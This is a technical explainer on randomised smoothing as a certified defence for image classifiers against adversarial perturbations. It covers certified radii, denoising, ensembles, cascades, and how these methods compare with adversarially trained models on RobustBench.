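Randomised smoothing is an averaging defence with provable robustness. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Other researchers proved weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest change the method can be guaranteed to withstand.

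### From votes to a certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P[ f(x + u) = c ].

If that class has probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image x + δ with

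‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

A normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is 84.1% and 2 when p is 97.7%. The certified radius R therefore grows with the amount of noise and with how consistently f classifies the noisy copies.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

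1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower limit for p from this count. The limit may be too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

When all n votes agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n). A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, and the limit is the value of p at which pⁿ = α. For 1,000 votes and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46, so the radius is 0.62 when σ = 0.25.

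An L∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by t makes a change of L2 length 55.4t. A radius of 0.62 therefore guarantees robustness only up to 2.8/255 in the L∞ norm. More votes help slowly:

| Unanimous votes, σ = 0.25 | Lower limit for p | L2 radius | Guaranteed L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

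The usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which would take about 4 trillion unanimous votes at this noise level. At σ = 0.5, about 27,000 would be enough, but the extra noise makes a unanimous vote much less likely.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small failure probability α.

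### Why the proof covers every attacker

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The clouds overlap, so the same noisy image could have come from either original, and f gives the same output for it in both cases. How much the clouds overlap depends only on the ratio of ‖δ‖ to σ.

Cohen and colleagues then ask which base classifier would do worst on the second cloud, given that it gets a share p of the first cloud right. It would make its mistakes where the second cloud is densest relative to the first, which is far out in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat border at right angles to δ. It classifies the second cloud correctly with probability

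Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with 1,000 votes, a change of length 0.25 can lower the right class's probability from 99.3% to 92.8% at worst, and a change of length 0.5 can lower it to 67.8%. The vote can change only beyond 0.62.

This argument makes no assumption about how the attacker finds δ. A white-box attacker can use EOT to follow the gradients of g, but the theorem covers every change such a search could return. It also holds for any f, even one with useless gradients. The defender only has to draw the noise after the attacker chooses the image, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could fit a change to them.

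Random resizing and shifting have no such proof because the sets of copies they produce from the original and altered images need not overlap. A resized copy of the altered image generally differs from every resized copy of the original, so a network can classify the two sets completely differently. Defences that used these transformations were claimed to work because the attacks tried against them had failed, and better attacks overturned those claims. A certificate is a claim about g, so a better attack cannot overturn it unless the proof or the code is wrong.

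Under the theorem, Gaussian noise on the input at the strength reported in "Ensemble everything everywhere" (σ = 0.1 or 0.2) would certify a radius of only 0.38 or 0.76, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. A perturbation size of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74.

In practice, a defender certifies the image they receive, which an attacker may already have altered. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the original image lies within that radius, so g gives both images the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that it doesn't change within the radius.

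Cohen and colleagues also prove that their radius is the best possible if we know only p about f. For any change longer than this radius, some base classifier with the same p would make g switch to another class. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise, a higher p or more information about f.

### Recognising images through the noise

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, it typically moves each pixel value by dozens of levels, and on a CIFAR image its L2 length is about 13.9, or 22 times the radius of 0.62. Ordinary networks classify such noisy images poorly, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives this as the reason that smoothing them works poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5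 and 37% at 1.0, with clean accuracies of 67% and 57%.

A defender can also remove the noise before classifying. Salman and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an existing classifier in 2020, and Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model for this in 2023. PixelDefend had cleaned images with a generative model earlier, and BPDA broke it. In the two newer methods, the defender adds fresh noise before denoising and takes a vote over the classifier's outputs, so the theorem applies with the denoiser and classifier together as f.

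Better denoising has raised certified accuracy considerably. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the diffusion method's certified accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 as 74.4% at radius 0, 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0.

The loss of clean accuracy is still large. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) used a classifier with 98.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With diffusion denoising and voting, the classifier got 89.5% of clean images right at σ = 0.25, 75.3% at σ = 0.5 and 48.6% at σ = 1, counting abstentions as errors. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still says that the method can certify robustness only against small attacks and that it reduces accuracy on clean images.

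### Several networks inside the vote

Ensembles can help because the radius depends on how consistently the base classifier handles noise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the logits of k networks for each noisy copy and use the result as one vote. If ζ is the correlation between two networks' responses to the same noise, averaging multiplies the variance of those responses by

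(1 + (k − 1)ζ) / k.

Suppose there are only two classes and the right one's lead varies normally under noise, with mean m and standard deviation s. Then p is Φ(m/s) and the radius is σm/s. Averaging leaves m unchanged if the networks have equal mean leads, so it multiplies the radius by

√( k / (1 + (k − 1)ζ) ).

This is the factor by which diversity increased the distance to the nearest error in the earlier linear example, with ζ in place of the cosine similarity between gradients. For linear networks, ζ equals this cosine similarity. At ζ = 0.5, ten networks increase the radius by 35%.

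The group tested ensembles of ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, using 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. "Consistency" training rewards a network for giving the same answer under different noise, and SmoothAdv is adversarial training adapted to smoothed classifiers. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
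|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| Noisy images | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 19.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 25.0 |

The ensembles gain up to 8 points with the simplest training but less than 2 with SmoothAdv, whose networks already respond more consistently to noise. At the largest radius, the training method matters more than the number of networks.

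Using the same computation to classify more noisy copies with one network would help much less, because extra copies only improve the estimate of p, while extra networks raise p. In the group's model of one image, going from one network to 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many copies increased it by 28%.

If ten networks each classify 100,000 copies, each image still requires a million runs. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number by fixing the target radius in advance and testing in stages, stopping once the votes show whether that radius can be certified. They also skip the remaining networks when the first few agree. Together, the two methods made certification up to 67 times faster, so an ensemble of ten could take less time than one network with the standard procedure.

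Training the members to differ can raise certified accuracy more than averaging alone. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5 of 21.9% for one network and 24.2% for a plain average of three. Training three networks to have large confidence margins and gradients that point in different directions raised this to 30.3%.

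They also explain why diverse gradients are more useful after smoothing. Let m now be the members' average lead in probability, and let β limit how fast their gradients change from place to place. An ensemble with equal weights is robust within radius r if the length of its average gradient is at most

m/r − βr,

and it cannot be robust there if the length exceeds m/r + βr. For ordinary networks, whose gradients can change sharply over a short distance, β is so large that these conditions say almost nothing. Averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise limits β to 2/σ². Even then, the first condition can guarantee robustness only up to a radius of about 0.7σ, because a lead in probability cannot exceed 1. The group therefore used it to design the training and certified the finished ensemble with Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

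### When certificates do not combine

An ensemble of certified models is not automatically certified itself. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied cascades, which try their members in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. Suppose the first member cannot certify its answer for a photograph, and the second certifies "cat". An attacker may find a nearby image for which the first member certifies "dog". The cascade then returns "dog", although it had certified "cat" for the original. Both members' certificates are correct, but neither covers the rule that chooses between them.

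Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that searches for such images. In the worst case, it reduced a cascade's accuracy to 11%, compared with a claimed certified accuracy of 97%. The cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single member.

A majority vote avoids this problem if more than half of the members are certified for the same answer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that counting certified members can underestimate an ensemble's robustness, since different changes to the input may fool different members. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs instead, the proof has to cover the average. In *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) choose the members' weights to maximise a proved lower bound on the right class's lead, without smoothing.

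Jeong and Shin showed how to certify a cascade. Their "multi-scale" method uses several strengths of noise, not several image sizes. It starts with the strongest noise and accepts the answer if one class has a probability above one half. Otherwise, that stage abstains and the method tries weaker noise. The certificate also accounts for how much the image would have to change before a stage that had abstained accepted another class.

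For example, suppose noise with σ = 1 gives cat 45% and dog 30%, so that stage abstains. Noise with σ = 0.25 then gives cat 95%, which alone would certify a radius of 0.41. The first stage could not output "dog" within a distance of Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52, so the radius remains 0.41. If dog had started at 45%, that distance, and therefore the certified radius, would be 0.13.

Compared with σ = 1 alone, this cascade and a fine-tuned denoiser raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 79.6% at radius 0 and from 6.4% to 8.8% at radius 2.0.

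Sun and colleagues use a separate network to choose the noise level for each image. They smooth this network too, so its choice provably stays the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the radii for the choice and the classification, and the two failure probabilities are added together. They checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The table compares certified accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, all with diffusion denoising.

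| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 |
| Cascade (Jeong and Shin) | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 |
| Chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 |

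Choosing the noise for each image beats the cascade at every radius here except 0. But a fixed σ of 0.5 beats both adaptive methods at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, even though the group fine-tuned the adaptive models but not this one. The results on ImageNet are similar, with σ = 0.5 ahead of the per-image method at every reported radius up to 1.5. The adaptive methods are mainly useful to a defender who wants some certificates at large radii without the low clean accuracy of σ = 1.

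### Certificates against the leaderboard

Adversarial training is still far ahead in measured robustness. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026, the best single model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The model with 75.28% in Bunzel's survey now ranks second, because an attack using BPDA reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

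The table compares these measurements with proved results for CIFAR-10. The proofs for the smoothed models hold within an L2 radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 | Proved accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.68 | 73.71 | none |
| MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network | 95.19 | 69.71 | none |
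| Small network trained for L∞ proofs | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.24 |
| Ten SmoothAdv networks, smoothed (Horváth and colleagues) | 52.4 | not reported | 25.0 |
| Noise chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 70.53 | not reported | 8.83 |

The true accuracy of the first two models may be lower than the table shows, and that of the smoothed models may be higher, so the gap between 73.71% and 25.0% doesn't measure how much more robust adversarial training is. But the SmoothAdv ensemble's robust accuracy can't exceed its low clean accuracy, since a model can't be robustly right on images it already gets wrong. Only the small network's robustness is known almost exactly among the models in the table, because its accuracy under attack and its proven accuracy differ by less than half a percentage point.

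The comparison at 8/255 also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because Gaussian noise naturally protects against L2 changes. An L2 certificate can be converted to an L∞ one, but the guaranteed radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.66/255. The common ImageNet limit of 4/255 would need an L2 radius of 6.1, and Horváth and colleagues' best certified accuracy at a radius of 3.5 is 18.8%. Larger pictures tolerate more noise, which partly offsets this loss. Cohen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a large rotation or a sticker on a road sign.

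Smoothing also takes much more computation when the model is in use. An adversarially trained network classifies an image in one run. With 10,000 noisy copies per image on a fast graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14.07 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with ordinary smoothing and 22.58 seconds with their own method. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

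Despite these costs, RobustBench's guidelines exempt randomised defences with concrete provable guarantees, such as Cohen and colleagues' method, from the criticism that randomised defences often only make gradient attacks harder.
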